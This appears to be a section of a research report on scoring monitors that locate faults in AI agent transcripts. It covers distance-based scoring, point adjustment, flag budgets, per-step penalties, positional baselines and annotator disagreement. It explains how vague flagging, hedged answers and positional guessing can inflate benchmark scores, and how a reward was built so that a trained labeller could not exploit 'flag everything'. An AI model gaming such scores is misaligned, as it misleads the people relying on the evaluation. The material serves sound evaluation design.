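Many benchmarks require a single step instead of probabilities, and the monitor's best choice depends on the scoring rule. The table shows the best answer under five scoring rules for two beliefs. In belief A, the earlier example, the fault has a 30% chance of being at step 20 and a 14% chance of being at each of steps 98 to 102. In belief B, the chances are 40% for step 20, 20% for step 100 and 40% for step 180.

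| Rule | What it rewards | Best answer, belief A | Best answer, belief B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | the likeliest step | 20 | 20 or 180 |
| Tolerance of ±2 | the likeliest window | 100 | within two steps of 20 or 180 |
| FSS, five-step window | the likeliest window, weighted towards its centre | 100 | 20 or 180 |
| Mean absolute error | the median step | 99 | 100 |
| Mean squared error | the mean step | 76 | 100 |

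In belief B, naming step 20 gives an expected absolute error of 0.2 × 80 + 0.4 × 160 = 80 steps, while naming step 100 gives 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 80 = 64. A monitor that minimises average distance will therefore name step 100, the least likely of the three candidates, and be 80 steps from the fault four times out of five. In belief A, a monitor that minimises mean squared error will name step 76, to which it assigns zero probability of being the fault.

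Naming the median is honest when a monitor is asked for the median, but it becomes hedging when the monitor is asked where the fault is and then graded by distance. *Locating Hidden Failures* grades each answer by exact match, by tolerances of one and three steps, and by mean absolute error. For a monitor with belief B, no single answer is best on all of these measures.

Capping the distance removes most of the problem. If every error of 21 steps or more counts as 21, then under belief B the expected error is 12.6 for naming step 20 and 16.8 for naming step 100. For one flag and one fault, the capped distance divided by 21 equals 1 minus the FSS, so the two measures are equivalent.

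### Point adjustment

Researchers who detect anomalies in time series, such as readings from servers or spacecraft, for years used a score that rewarded vague flagging. Their labels usually mark a stretch of abnormal readings instead of a single point. Under point adjustment, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, a detector that flags any point in such a stretch gets credit for every point in it before the benchmark calculates F1. The reasoning was that one alert is enough to make an operator look at the whole stretch.

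The adjustment can raise a detector's scores substantially. In a worked example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises precision from 0.75 to 0.92, recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85. Long anomalies also hide false alarms. In an example in *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), precision is 0.8 despite two false alarms, because one detected stretch supplies so many correct points.

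Suppose anomalies make up 10% of a series, in stretches of 100 points, and a detector flags 2% of all points at random. It has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of hitting a given stretch at least once. With the adjustment, one hit counts all 100 points as correctly flagged, while each false alarm counts as only one point. The detector's F1 is about 0.85 with the adjustment and 0.03 without it.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed in theory and experiments that random scores could match the best published detectors this way. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, reproduced the effect on artificial data, where random scores reached an F1 of 0.891.

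A tolerance window has a similar effect on a transcript. With a tolerance of ±5, a single flag on any of eleven steps counts as finding a one-step fault. The inflation is milder because a hit earns credit for one fault instead of eleven steps, but recall has the same weakness.

### The replacements and their weaknesses

Several replacements limit when a hit counts. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes one that requires a flag within the first k points of the anomaly and another that requires flags on at least K% of it. Others measure closeness differently. The affiliation score divides the series into one zone per anomaly and gives credit according to how close the flags in each zone are to that zone's anomaly. Volume under the surface (VUS) gives the labels soft edges, then averages a detector's results over many edge widths and flagging thresholds.

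Yang and colleagues compared the scores that these metrics gave to four real detectors and to random predictions, using artificial and real data.

| Metric | Average for real detectors | Average for random predictions |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on single points | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Point adjustment | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Adjustment with a time limit | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Adjustment with K% coverage | 0.74 | 0.08 |
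| Time-tolerant F-score | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Affiliation | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| VUS, precision-recall version | 0.67 | 0.06 |

The coverage rule keeps the scores of random predictions low, but it gives no credit for near misses. When a fault is one step long, a flag has to hit it exactly to cover any of it. The time limit starts at the beginning of the anomaly, so it also gives no credit to a flag just before or after a one-step fault. Of the rules in the table that do credit near misses, the time-tolerant F-score and VUS separate real detectors from random ones far better than affiliation does.

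Lyu tested the replacements more aggressively, running 41 detectors with no skill, such as random noise, random walks and randomly placed spikes, on each of 250 series. Lyu then checked whether they reached 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors. The table shows how often they did, by the number of attempts a cheat could choose from.

| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
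|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS, ROC version | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS, precision-recall version | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Adjustment with 50% coverage | 2% | 8% | 14% |

With one attempt, none of the replacements for point adjustment is badly inflated. With the best of 41 attempts, affiliation does worse than point adjustment, which reaches about 76%. Even a single random attempt has a median affiliation score of 0.68. Affiliation also penalizes displacement very little. When Lyu shifted correct answers by up to four times the length of a typical anomaly, the shifted answers still scored almost as well as the best real detector.

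The two versions of VUS use the same soft labels, but the ROC version measures false alarms against the number of normal points, while the precision-recall version measures them against the number of correct flags. When anomalies are rare, a detector can raise many false alarms without flagging a large share of the normal points, but its precision falls sharply. A transcript with one fault in 200 steps has the same imbalance. The wide monitor's 39 false alarms cover only 20% of the sound steps, yet they reduce its exact-step precision to 0.025.

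Metrics that account for precision can still be gamed. On one of Lyu's other datasets, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, the best of 41 random attempts came close to the best real detector on 25% of series under the precision-recall version of VUS. On another dataset, where the real detectors were strong, almost no metric was inflated much. How easily a score can be gamed therefore depends partly on how good the real detectors are.

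Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) took a stricter approach in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*. They listed nine properties that a metric should have. For example, extra alarms within an anomaly already detected should lower the score, and so should every false alarm. None of the 37 existing metrics they analysed has all nine properties. They then built LARM, which does.

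LARM would penalize the wide and scattered monitors, but it can't reward a near miss. One of the nine properties is that moving a false alarm within the same normal stretch must not change the score. In the constructed transcript, steps 101 to 200 form one such stretch, so flags at steps 103 and 200 must score the same. Wagner and colleagues accept this because they assume that the labels are correct and that every alarm outside them leads to a wasted investigation. A reader who opens a transcript at step 103 will probably still find a fault at step 100, so this property is wrong for transcripts, though the penalty for extra alarms is worth keeping.

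### Flag budgets

A benchmark can limit vague flagging by allowing each monitor a fixed number of flags per run. Yang and colleagues describe one version, precision at K, which scores only the K points the monitor rates most suspicious, where K is the number of truly anomalous points. It suits readers who have time to check only a few alerts. In their tests, random predictions averaged 0.06 on this measure.

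The budget has to count flagged steps, not spans, because a monitor allowed one span could flag the whole transcript. It also has to suit the tolerance and the length of the transcript. B flags with a tolerance of ±k can cover up to B × (2k + 1) steps, so three flags at ±5 can cover 33 steps, which is about a sixth of a 200-step transcript but all of a 30-step one.

Flags within the budget carry no penalty, so a monitor with very high confidence that the fault is at step 100 can add two guesses elsewhere without lowering its score. Every monitor will therefore use its full budget, and the benchmark won't show which ones needed it.

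### Charges for flagged steps

Suppose a monitor scores 1 for flagging the fault and loses c for each step it flags. Flagging a step then raises its expected score only if it estimates the probability of a fault there at more than c. With a penalty of 0.05, its best strategy is to flag exactly the steps it rates more than 5% likely to contain the fault. The penalty therefore rewards the monitor for flagging according to its true estimates, even though it reports no probabilities.

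A penalty per flag no longer works once near misses get credit. Suppose the nearest flag scores 1 − D/21, where D is its distance from the fault. The wide monitor gets 1 with forty flags, so it stays above silence only if the penalty is below 0.025. The scattered monitor gets 0.76 with twenty flags, so it falls below silence only if the penalty is above 0.038. No penalty per flag correctly places the wide monitor above silence and the scattered monitor below it.

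A score needs to penalize scattered flags more than adjacent ones because each scattered flag sends the reader to a different part of the transcript. Yang and colleagues describe a metric that does this, the latency and sparsity-aware F-score, which divides the series into fixed windows and counts all the false alarms in one window as a single error. With windows of 20 steps, the wide monitor has one error and the scattered monitor has nine. The Numenta benchmark's score also penalizes false alarms more when they are further from an anomaly, but the penalty soon levels off. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the Numenta score averaged 0.293 for random predictions and 0.297 for real detectors.

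Penalizing a monitor for each step it covers avoids the need for fixed windows. A step is covered if it is within ten steps of any flag, which is roughly the area a reader would search under a tolerant score. The wide monitor covers 60 steps and the scattered monitor covers all 200. Any penalty between about 0.004 and 0.016 per covered step ranks the monitors correctly, with exact first, then near, then wide, then silent, and the others below.

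The multi-event contingency table that Ebert describes already works much like this. A larger window makes both hits and false alarms more likely. With a 21-step window and the Hanssen and Kuipers discriminant, the wide monitor scores 0.70 and the scattered monitor scores 0, the same as a monitor that flags nothing. In effect, each sound step covered lowers the score by 1/199. This penalty shrinks as transcripts get longer. In a 1,000-step run, the same wide span would score 0.94, although the reader would have just as much to search. A fixed penalty per covered step avoids this problem.

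### Rewards that collapse when everything is flagged

The researchers behind *Locating Hidden Failures* faced vague flagging while training Scout, a small model that labels each step of a run as correct or incorrect. They wanted a reward that neither "flag everything" nor "flag nothing" could exploit. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that the model leaves alone and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it catches. Averaging the two gives 0.5 to a model that never flags anything. They multiplied them instead:

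step reward = R_c × R_i

The reward is 0 if the model flags every step, which makes R_c 0, or flags none, which makes R_i 0. When a run has no mistakes, however, R_i is undefined, and the model earns the step reward only by labelling every step as correct.

The product stays at 0 until the model catches at least one real mistake, so early in training there may be nothing to learn from. The full reward therefore gives the product a weight of 0.7 and adds 0.3 for correctly judging whether the run contains a mistake, so a model that flags every step of a faulty run still earns 0.3.

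The table applies the product and the two kinds of charge to the seven monitors. Both charges use a near-miss credit of 1 − D/21, where D is the number of steps between the fault and the nearest flag. The credit is 0 if D is 21 or more.

| Monitor | Charge of 0.02 per flag | Charge of 0.01 per covered step | R_c × R_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Near | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Wide | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
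| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last | −0.02 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Far | −0.02 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Scattered | 0.36 | −1.24 | 0 |

The product is close to zero only when one of its factors is. The wide monitor still scores 0.80 because its 39 false alarms are a small share of the 199 sound steps, while the near monitor scores 0. Counting a flag within five steps as a catch would raise the near monitor to 0.99, but it would also give the scattered monitor 0.90, more than the wide one. Replacing R_c with precision within five steps corrects this ranking. The near monitor then scores 1, the wide monitor 0.28 and the scattered monitor 0.10, and flagging all 200 steps scores 0.06.

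## Scores that guessing can earn

A benchmark that lets each monitor name only one step per run prevents vague flagging, but a monitor can still earn credit by guessing. It might land near the fault by luck, or always name a position where faults are common. For example, the last monitor always names the final step.

The usual remedy is to measure skill, the gain over a simple reference method:

skill = (score − reference score) ÷ (perfect score − reference score)

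A perfect monitor has a skill of 1, one that equals the reference has a skill of 0, and one that does worse than the reference has a negative skill. If a monitor is right in 40% of runs and the reference in 20%, the monitor's skill is 0.25, because its 20-point lead is a quarter of the 80 points between the reference and a perfect score.

### The chance of a lucky hit

Suppose a monitor picks one of a run's T steps at random. If the fault is at least k steps from both ends, 2k + 1 of the possible picks fall within k steps of it, so the chance of a hit is (2k + 1)/T. With a tolerance of ±5, that is 11/200, or 5.5%, in a 200-step run.

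Near an end, part of the window lies outside the run. If the fault is equally likely to be at any step, the average chance is:

((2k + 1)T − k(k + 1)) ÷ T²

This makes little difference at 200 steps, where the chance becomes 5.4%. At 22 steps it lowers the chance from 50% to 44%, and at ten steps the chance is 80%.

A benchmark's mean run length gives a first estimate of the score that guessing can earn. The simple formula gives about 7% for LongRCA Bench, where runs average 156 steps, and about half for Who&When, where they average 22. This estimate can be too low. The chance of a hit rises steeply as runs get shorter, so short runs raise the average more than long ones lower it. The hand-crafted runs in Who&When average 51.6 steps, which suggests a 1.9% chance of guessing the exact step, but averaging the chances run by run gives 4.2%.

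Zhang and colleagues publish the number of runs and the mean length for each source in LongRCA Bench, which is enough for a better estimate.

| Source | Runs | Mean length (steps) | Chance within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 128 | 287.0 | 3.8% |
| Terminal work | 42 | 272.1 | 4.0% |
| Travel planning | 685 | 165.9 | 6.5% |
| Web tasks | 177 | 58.8 | 17.8% |
| Service tasks | 108 | 54.6 | 19.1% |
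| All | 1,140 | 156.3 | 9.1% |

The true figure is probably a little higher, since lengths also vary within each source. FALAT, the weakest method on the benchmark, came within five steps in 12.5% of runs, so it was only about three points better than random guessing.

The mean is even more misleading for Who&When. Its 126 algorithm-generated runs have at most ten steps, so step 5 is within five steps of every step in them. A monitor that always named step 5 would therefore score at least 68% on the whole benchmark at ±5, and one that guessed at random would score over 60%.

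How to interpret a near miss also depends on how often guessing would produce one. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Ramesh Naagarajan and Stefan Streif ran GPT-4o as a monitor on 143 TRAIL transcripts. It never named the labelled step exactly but came within two steps in 18% of them. Judging by the transcript lengths and exact-guess rates they report, a random guess would come that close in roughly 15% to 25% of transcripts, so the 18% is little evidence that the monitor can find the right area. The lack of exact hits is stranger, because random guessing should have produced about seven. One possible explanation is that the monitor's step numbers were off by a constant amount.

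### Rules that use only position

Faults aren't spread evenly through runs, so a fixed position can be a much better guess than a random one. Naagarajan and Streif score three rules on each set of runs: always name the first step, always name the middle step, and always name the last step. None of them requires reading the transcript. The positional lift of a monitor is:

lift = monitor's accuracy − accuracy of the best positional rule

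Picking the best of three rules on the same runs used for grading would make the baseline slightly too strong, because one rule may lead by luck. The researchers therefore pick the rule on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average the results over 2,000 random splits. In the main comparison, this lowered the baseline by about one percentage point on average and didn't change the sign of any lift. They also calculate an interval for each lift and test whether the monitor's lead could be due to luck, applying a correction when they test many monitors together.

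The table shows some of their results. The first four rows come from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop.

| Runs | Failures | Best positional rule | Rule's accuracy | Best monitor's accuracy | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Llama 8B agent | 110 | last | 0.96 | 0.12 | −0.85 |
| Airline, Llama 8B agent | 34 | last | 0.88 | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| Airline, Llama 70B agent | 39 | last | 0.67 | 0.31 | −0.36 |
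| Airline, Qwen 7B agent | 47 | last | 0.15 | 0.32 | +0.17 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 58 | last | 0.12 | 0.17 | +0.05 |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 126 | first | 0.16 | 0.30 | +0.14 |

Always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time in the first three rows, where the agents mostly gave up. An agent that stops early and hands the customer to a human has taken no wrong action to label as the decisive error, so the label goes to the point where it gave up, which is by definition at or near the end. The Qwen agent more often did something harmful, such as making a wrong change to a booking, and the last-step rule is rarely right there.

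Small positive lifts also call for caution. On the hand-crafted runs, a text-based method beat the last-step rule by five points, but that is a difference of only three runs out of 58.

The same kind of check works when a monitor names the responsible agent. On LongRCA Bench, a rule that always names the role most often at fault in each source is right in 40.3% of runs. It beats five of the six methods Zhang and colleagues tested; the sixth, RCTA, was right in 51.1%. They took the role frequencies from the same runs they graded, which somewhat inflates the rule's score. They report no such baseline for naming the step at fault.

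### Which monitors beat the baseline

Naagarajan and Streif made 30 comparisons, each testing a method against the matching positional rule on one set of runs. Only six showed a clear gain for the method after correction for multiple tests, and in all six a language model was looking for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Position helps little on those problems. The best positional rule is about 1.1 times as accurate as a random guess there, compared with 1.9 to 3.3 times on the agent benchmarks. On school-level problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B found the first error in 52% of the faulty solutions, while the best positional rule found it in 19%.

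None of the pairs on agent runs passed. Even the lifts of +0.17 and +0.14 in the table were too uncertain to count.

Several published systems, however, beat the baseline on agent runs. Naagarajan and Streif couldn't rerun the specialist models, whose weights are not public, so they applied the correction to ten published accuracies on Who&When. Six beat the baseline. On the algorithm-generated runs, RAFFLES, in which one model proposes a fault and others check the reasoning, reached 51.6%, 36 points above the first-step rule. Two results from AgenTracer, a model trained for this task, also beat the baseline, as did CORRECT, which uses error patterns from earlier failures. On the hand-crafted runs, CHIEF reached 29.3% and RAFFLES 27.6%, against 12.1% for the last-step rule. The best result from the original Who&When paper was 8.6%, below that rule.

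These verdicts depend on which rules the baseline includes. When Naagarajan and Streif allowed it to guess any fixed step number, always guessing the second step worked best on the algorithm-generated runs and was right 26.0% of the time. The table compares this with the original paper's best accuracy on those runs, which was slightly lower at 25.4%.

| Reference | Reference accuracy | Skill of the 25.4% result |
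|---|---|---|
| Random step | 0.120 | 0.15 |
| Always the first step | 0.159 | 0.11 |
| Always the second step | 0.260 | −0.01 |

(The original paper gives 0.191 for random guessing, but that would imply typical runs of about five steps, and these average 8.7.)

The best RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT results are at least 12 points above the second-step rule. But that rule, which requires no reading, still has a lift of about +0.10 over the three original rules. A positive lift shows only that a monitor beat the rules in the baseline, so the baseline should include every simple rule that the benchmark's designers can think of.

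### Lift with a tolerance

Positional lift extends directly to a tolerance of ±k:

lift at ±k = monitor's accuracy at ±k − best positional rule's accuracy at ±k

The baseline has to be recalculated for every k because a wider window also helps the positional rules, some more than others. With exact matching, each rule covers one step. At ±5, the middle-step rule covers eleven steps, while the first-step and last-step rules cover only six each because the rest of their window lies outside the run.

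Suppose a benchmark has ten runs of 21 steps, with faults at steps 1, 1, 1, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14, 15 and 21. A monitor finds the exact step in four runs, comes within two steps in five runs, and comes within five steps in six runs.

| Tolerance | Always first | Always middle | Always last | Monitor | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| ±2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
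| ±5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

At ±5, always naming step 11 scores as well as the monitor, so the monitor has no lift over that guess. Keeping the exact-match baseline of 0.3 would wrongly give it a lift of 0.3.

In the SIRCA results on Who&When's algorithm-generated runs, a tolerance of one step (±1) raised the older methods' scores by 22.4 points on average. The labelled fault is the first step in about 16% of these runs and the second step in about 26%. Always naming the second step therefore scores at least 42% at ±1, a gain of at least 16 points without reading the runs. Much of the older methods' gain could come from guessing in the same way. SIRCA leads the second-step rule by 18 points on exact steps and by at most 15 at ±1.

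Lift eventually shrinks as the tolerance widens, because at a wide enough tolerance every rule is right. The skill formula corrects for this by dividing lift by the room left above the baseline, but the result becomes unstable when little room is left. On the τ-bench retail runs, where the baseline is 0.96, the best monitor's skill is −23.3. Naagarajan and Streif also report a version that never divides by less than 0.10, which gives −8.5. Plain lift is easier to interpret in such cases, as long as the benchmark publishes the baseline next to it.

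### The threshold for useful skill in the FSS

Similarly, a fractions skill score (FSS) above 0 doesn't show that a forecast is better than guessing. Forecasters usually call a forecast useful if its FSS exceeds (1 + f)/2, where f is the share of positions with an event. With one fault in 200 steps, this threshold is 0.5025.

Roberts and Lean described the threshold as the score of a forecast that gives the value f everywhere, judged at single grid squares. Antonio and Aitchison, following earlier work by Skok, show that the formula doesn't match this description. The even forecast has a mean squared error of f(1 − f), and the threshold comes from dividing that by 2f:

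1 − f(1 − f) ÷ 2f = (1 + f)/2

But 2f is the reference for a different forecast, which marks a random share f of the squares as rainy. If we use the even forecast throughout, the reference is f² + f and the score is 2f/(1 + f), which is only 0.01 for one fault in 200 steps.

Antonio and Aitchison replace the threshold with the score of a forecast that marks each position at random with probability f. For a transcript and a window of n steps, their formula becomes:

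random FSS = 2f² ÷ (2f² + f(1 − f)/n + s²)

Here s² is the variance of the observed window fractions. On a map, n² replaces n because an n × n window has n² squares. If we ignore the ends of the transcript, the expression simplifies to 2n/(2T + n − 1) for a single fault in T steps. The table compares the two thresholds in a 200-step transcript and includes the score for giving every step a suspicion of 1/200.

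| Window (steps) | Customary threshold | Random flags | Equal suspicion | Near monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 21 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| 51 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.94 |

The usual threshold is far too strict for small windows. With a 21-step window, a flag must be within ten steps of the fault to pass, even though a flag up to 18 steps away beats random flagging. For windows longer than about two thirds of the transcript, the threshold is too lenient, because random flags pass it.

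Antonio and Aitchison found both problems in forecasts of six-hour rainfall over East Africa. The forecast for 1 March 2019 beat the random forecast at every window size but didn't reach the customary threshold until windows were about 100 km wide. The forecast for 15 March beat the random one only in windows smaller than about 200 km, yet it reached the customary threshold at about 2,500 km, where it tended to put more rain in the areas that had less. The forecast for 31 May passed the threshold at about 1,500 km without beating the random forecast at any size. Antonio and Aitchison picked these cases for being striking, so we can't tell from them how often the two thresholds disagree. But because a forecast can have skill at some scales and lose it at larger ones, looking for a single scale above which it is useful can mislead.

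Random flags are still a weak reference for monitors that report suspicion scores, because giving every step equal suspicion scores better at every window size in the table. Antonio and Aitchison also suggest comparing forecasts with climatology, the long-term average for the place and season. The equivalent for transcripts is to spread suspicion according to where faults occurred in other runs. If monitors can only flag steps, the benchmark can score the positional rules with the FSS at each window size.

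### Position as legitimate evidence

A monitor's designer could object that a step's position is evidence about where the fault is. If agents usually fail by giving up at the end, a good monitor should favour the last steps. A developer who wants to find the fault has no reason to care whether the monitor located it by reading the steps or by guessing where faults usually occur.

Lift subtracts the same amount from every monitor's accuracy on a given set of runs, so it doesn't change their ranking or stop them from using position. A monitor still scores best by naming the step it rates most likely to contain the fault, whatever evidence it used, so lift adds no incentive to hedge. Lift only shows whether a monitor is worth running. If always naming the last step is right 96% of the time, a monitor that is right 90% of the time costs more to run and finds fewer faults.

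The objection is also weaker when the pattern doesn't carry over to new runs. On the same airline tasks, the last-step rule was right 88% of the time for the Llama 8B agent and 15% of the time for the Qwen agent. A monitor that learned from the first agent to favour the end of a run would do badly on the second. The pattern can also come from the labelling convention. The positional rules fell to near chance when Naagarajan and Streif kept only faults they could verify by replaying the run.

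On the other hand, a monitor can understand the transcript and still have a negative lift if the labels define the fault differently. GPT-4o did badly on the airline runs partly because it looked for an early cause, while the labels marked the point where the agent gave up. Naagarajan and Streif tested the effect of this mismatch by explaining the labeling convention in the instructions to another model, Mistral-Small-24B. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the Llama 8B runs and from 5% to 31% on the Llama 70B runs. It still trailed the last-step rule on both, but on the 8B runs the mismatch had caused nearly all of the gap.

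## When people disagree about where the fault is

A label is a person's judgement, though this report has so far treated it as the truth. Someone else reading the same transcript might have chosen a different step. This suggests another reason for tolerance windows, separate from helping the reader. If two careful annotators could place the same mistake at steps 100 and 103, a monitor that names step 103 may be right, and exact matching would penalize it only because the benchmark's label came from the annotator who chose step 100.

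The argument works only if annotators disagree often and by small distances, so that a narrow window around one person's answer usually contains the other's. They do disagree often, but usually by large distances.

### How far apart annotators are

For LongRCA Bench, 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science labelled failed runs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. In 294 runs, two or three of them labelled the same transcript independently, which gives 310 pairs of labels to compare. Each annotator chose a step and named the role responsible, such as the planner or the agent that books lodging. Zhang and colleagues report how far apart the chosen steps were.

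| Gap between two annotators | All 310 pairs | 205 pairs that blamed the same role | 105 pairs that blamed different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 10.0% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 6 to 20 steps | 11.6% | 8.3% | 18.1% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |
| Median gap | 5 steps | 0 steps | 42 steps |

Of the 185 pairs that disagreed, only 31 were within five steps of each other, and some of those were probably close by chance. Judging by the lengths of the benchmark's runs, a second annotator who chose at random would land one to five steps from the first about 8% of the time, or in about 15 of the 185 pairs.

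A window of ±5 steps raises agreement only from 40.3% to 50.3%. Even a window of ±20, which spans 41 steps, would leave 38.1% of the pairs in disagreement. Most of these annotators disagreed about which event was the fault, and often about which agent was to blame, rather than about exactly where the same event occurred.

The window also helps a second human annotator no more than it helps a poor monitor. It adds 10 percentage points to the agreement between annotators and 10 to 13 points to the scores of the six methods tested on the full benchmark. If it mainly absorbed small differences between annotators, it should help a careful human much more than a monitor that usually points to the wrong event.

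These figures describe annotators' first answers. Two experts later resolved the disagreements, and a final review removed 60 of 1,200 runs because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. The published labels are probably more reliable than any one annotator's, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often a second pair of experts would choose the same labels.

AI models that label transcripts disagree in a similar way. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked several models to name the first mistake in each of 57 coding-agent runs, ten of which had succeeded. GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3 gave the same answer in 21 runs and came within three steps of each other in only three more.

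### Whether disagreement changes the ranking

Unreliable labels matter less if the same monitor scores best whichever labels are chosen. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the 294 runs with more than one label, picked one annotator's answer at random for each run, and scored all six methods against those answers. They repeated this 10,000 times. RCTA, their own method, had the best exact-step accuracy every time and the best accuracy at ±5 in 99.7% of the draws.

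The order of all six methods was less stable, especially with the window. It stayed the same in 98.4% of draws under exact matching but in only 72.2% at ±5, probably because three of the weaker methods had similar average scores at ±5 (17.3%, 15.9% and 14.4%). Each score typically varied over a range of about four points, so a different set of labels could easily reorder these three.

RCTA's lead therefore doesn't depend on whose labels the benchmark uses. The labels could still be wrong, because all the annotators followed the same rules and could share the same bias.

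### Why some annotators agree more

Annotators agreed much more in RootSE, a set of 102 failed coding runs that Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, built to test their monitor. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 for the faulty step. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people rarely pick the same step by chance in a run of about 50 steps, so a kappa of 0.78 implies they chose the same step in nearly 80% of runs. The equivalent kappa for LongRCA would be just under 0.40.

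Some of the difference comes from the runs themselves. Wang and colleagues started with 500 candidates and removed those with ambiguous task descriptions, which left 412, and then those whose tests checked unstated requirements, which left 364. They then kept only runs with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests may come from separate mistakes. This left 102 runs, each by a single agent, so annotators never had to decide which agent was responsible.

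The labelling procedure differed too. RootSE had two annotators, who helped write the guideline they followed. They were to mark a step only when the agent had settled on a flawed direction, not while it was still considering several ideas. LongRCA's annotators also had fixed rules and practised on 100 runs, but there were 22 of them and they labelled five kinds of task. We can't separate the effect of cleaner runs from that of a closer team using the published figures.

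Other datasets also show how much agreement depends on the setting. In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had experts label the root causes of errors in short business workflows. The table includes their result and one that uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of annotators.

| Dataset | Average steps | Agreement | How annotators worked |
|---|---|---|---|
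| LongRCA Bench, by Zhang and colleagues | 156 | 40% exact | independently |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | not reported | alpha 0.64 | independently |
| AgentEval, by Guo and colleagues | 3.8 to 6.1 | 81% exact, kappa 0.74 | independently |
| RootSE, by Wang and colleagues | 52 | kappa 0.78 | independently, with a guideline they helped to write |
| *Failure as a Process*, by Zhao and colleagues | 42 | kappa 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label | by reviewing a draft that an AI model had written |

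The highest agreement figures warrant the most caution. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft each annotation with supporting evidence, and two people then checked it against the full transcript. Reviewers who start from the same draft may agree because neither changed it.

### Competing definitions of the fault

Annotators can also disagree because they are looking for different things. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by marking three points in each of their 1,184 failed coding runs: the decisive error, the point of no return (after which the agent never recovered), and the first visible sign of trouble. The median point of no return was about step 12, roughly five steps after the median decisive error and four before the median first sign.

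A window of ±2 steps would usually accept either the decisive error or the point of no return, since the two were at most two steps apart in 56.1% of runs. But they were more than ten steps apart in 239 runs, and the first visible sign usually comes more than five steps after the decisive error, so even a ±5 window would miss it.

Telling the monitor which definition the labels use is better than allowing a tolerance of a few steps. It more than doubled Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy on one set of airline runs, and a tolerance of that size usually adds far less.

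People who share a definition can still disagree about what the agents should have done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) describes a run in which one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and so considers it a mistake to start by writing code, while another finds that acceptable.

### Several real faults in one run

Annotators who agree about every mistake may still choose different ones when they can name only one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* found more than one faulty span in 81.1% of 143 TRAIL transcripts, with an average of 4.01.

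For their benchmark, MP-Bench, In and colleagues had three experts independently judge every step of 289 runs and mark as many steps as they liked. The experts still often disagreed, even though they didn't have to choose a single step. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 56.1% were marked by only one expert, 27.8% by two, and 16.2% by all three.

### Faults that replay can't confirm

Replaying a run is a way to check a label without asking another person. Three groups have tried this, and their results seem to contradict each other.

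| Study | What the replay tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naagarajan and Streif | Did some step make the goal unreachable? | yes in 66 of 596 failed runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Does the run succeed if a person corrects the labelled step? | yes in 30 of 30 runs |
| Shen and colleagues | Does the agent's own chance of success fall at the labelled step? | yes at 31 of 95 steps |

Naagarajan and Streif used customer-service tasks, where success depends on the final state of a database. They looked for the earliest change by the agent after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Only 11.1% of failures had such a change. In the others, the label marked the point where the agent gave up. For the same agent, the share was 2.3% on retail tasks and 36.4% on airline tasks. It reached 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on a newer set of telecom tasks.

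The other 89% of labels may still be right, because replay of this kind confirms only irreversible mistakes. If an agent misreads the refund policy and refuses a valid request, it has made a mistake at an identifiable step, even though a correct refund would still be possible afterwards.

Wang and colleagues tested whether correcting the labelled step would be enough for a run to succeed. In 30 randomly chosen runs, annotators replaced that step with a correct one, without looking at the reference solution, and let the agent continue. Every run then succeeded. This is good evidence that the labelled steps matter, but the study didn't compare these corrections with corrections to other steps. If a correction five steps later would also have worked, the test can't show which step should be labelled.

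Shen and colleagues measured the agent's chance of success throughout a run. They restarted a coding agent many times from different points in 47 failed runs, an average of 331 restarts per run, and recorded how often it went on to succeed. If V(hₜ) is the chance of success after step t, the loss at that step is:

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

Four AI models had labelled the first mistake in these runs. The researchers directly tested 95 of the labelled steps. The measured chance of success didn't fall at all at 64 of them, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only four. A human annotator's labels were little better, with no fall at five of the ten steps tested.

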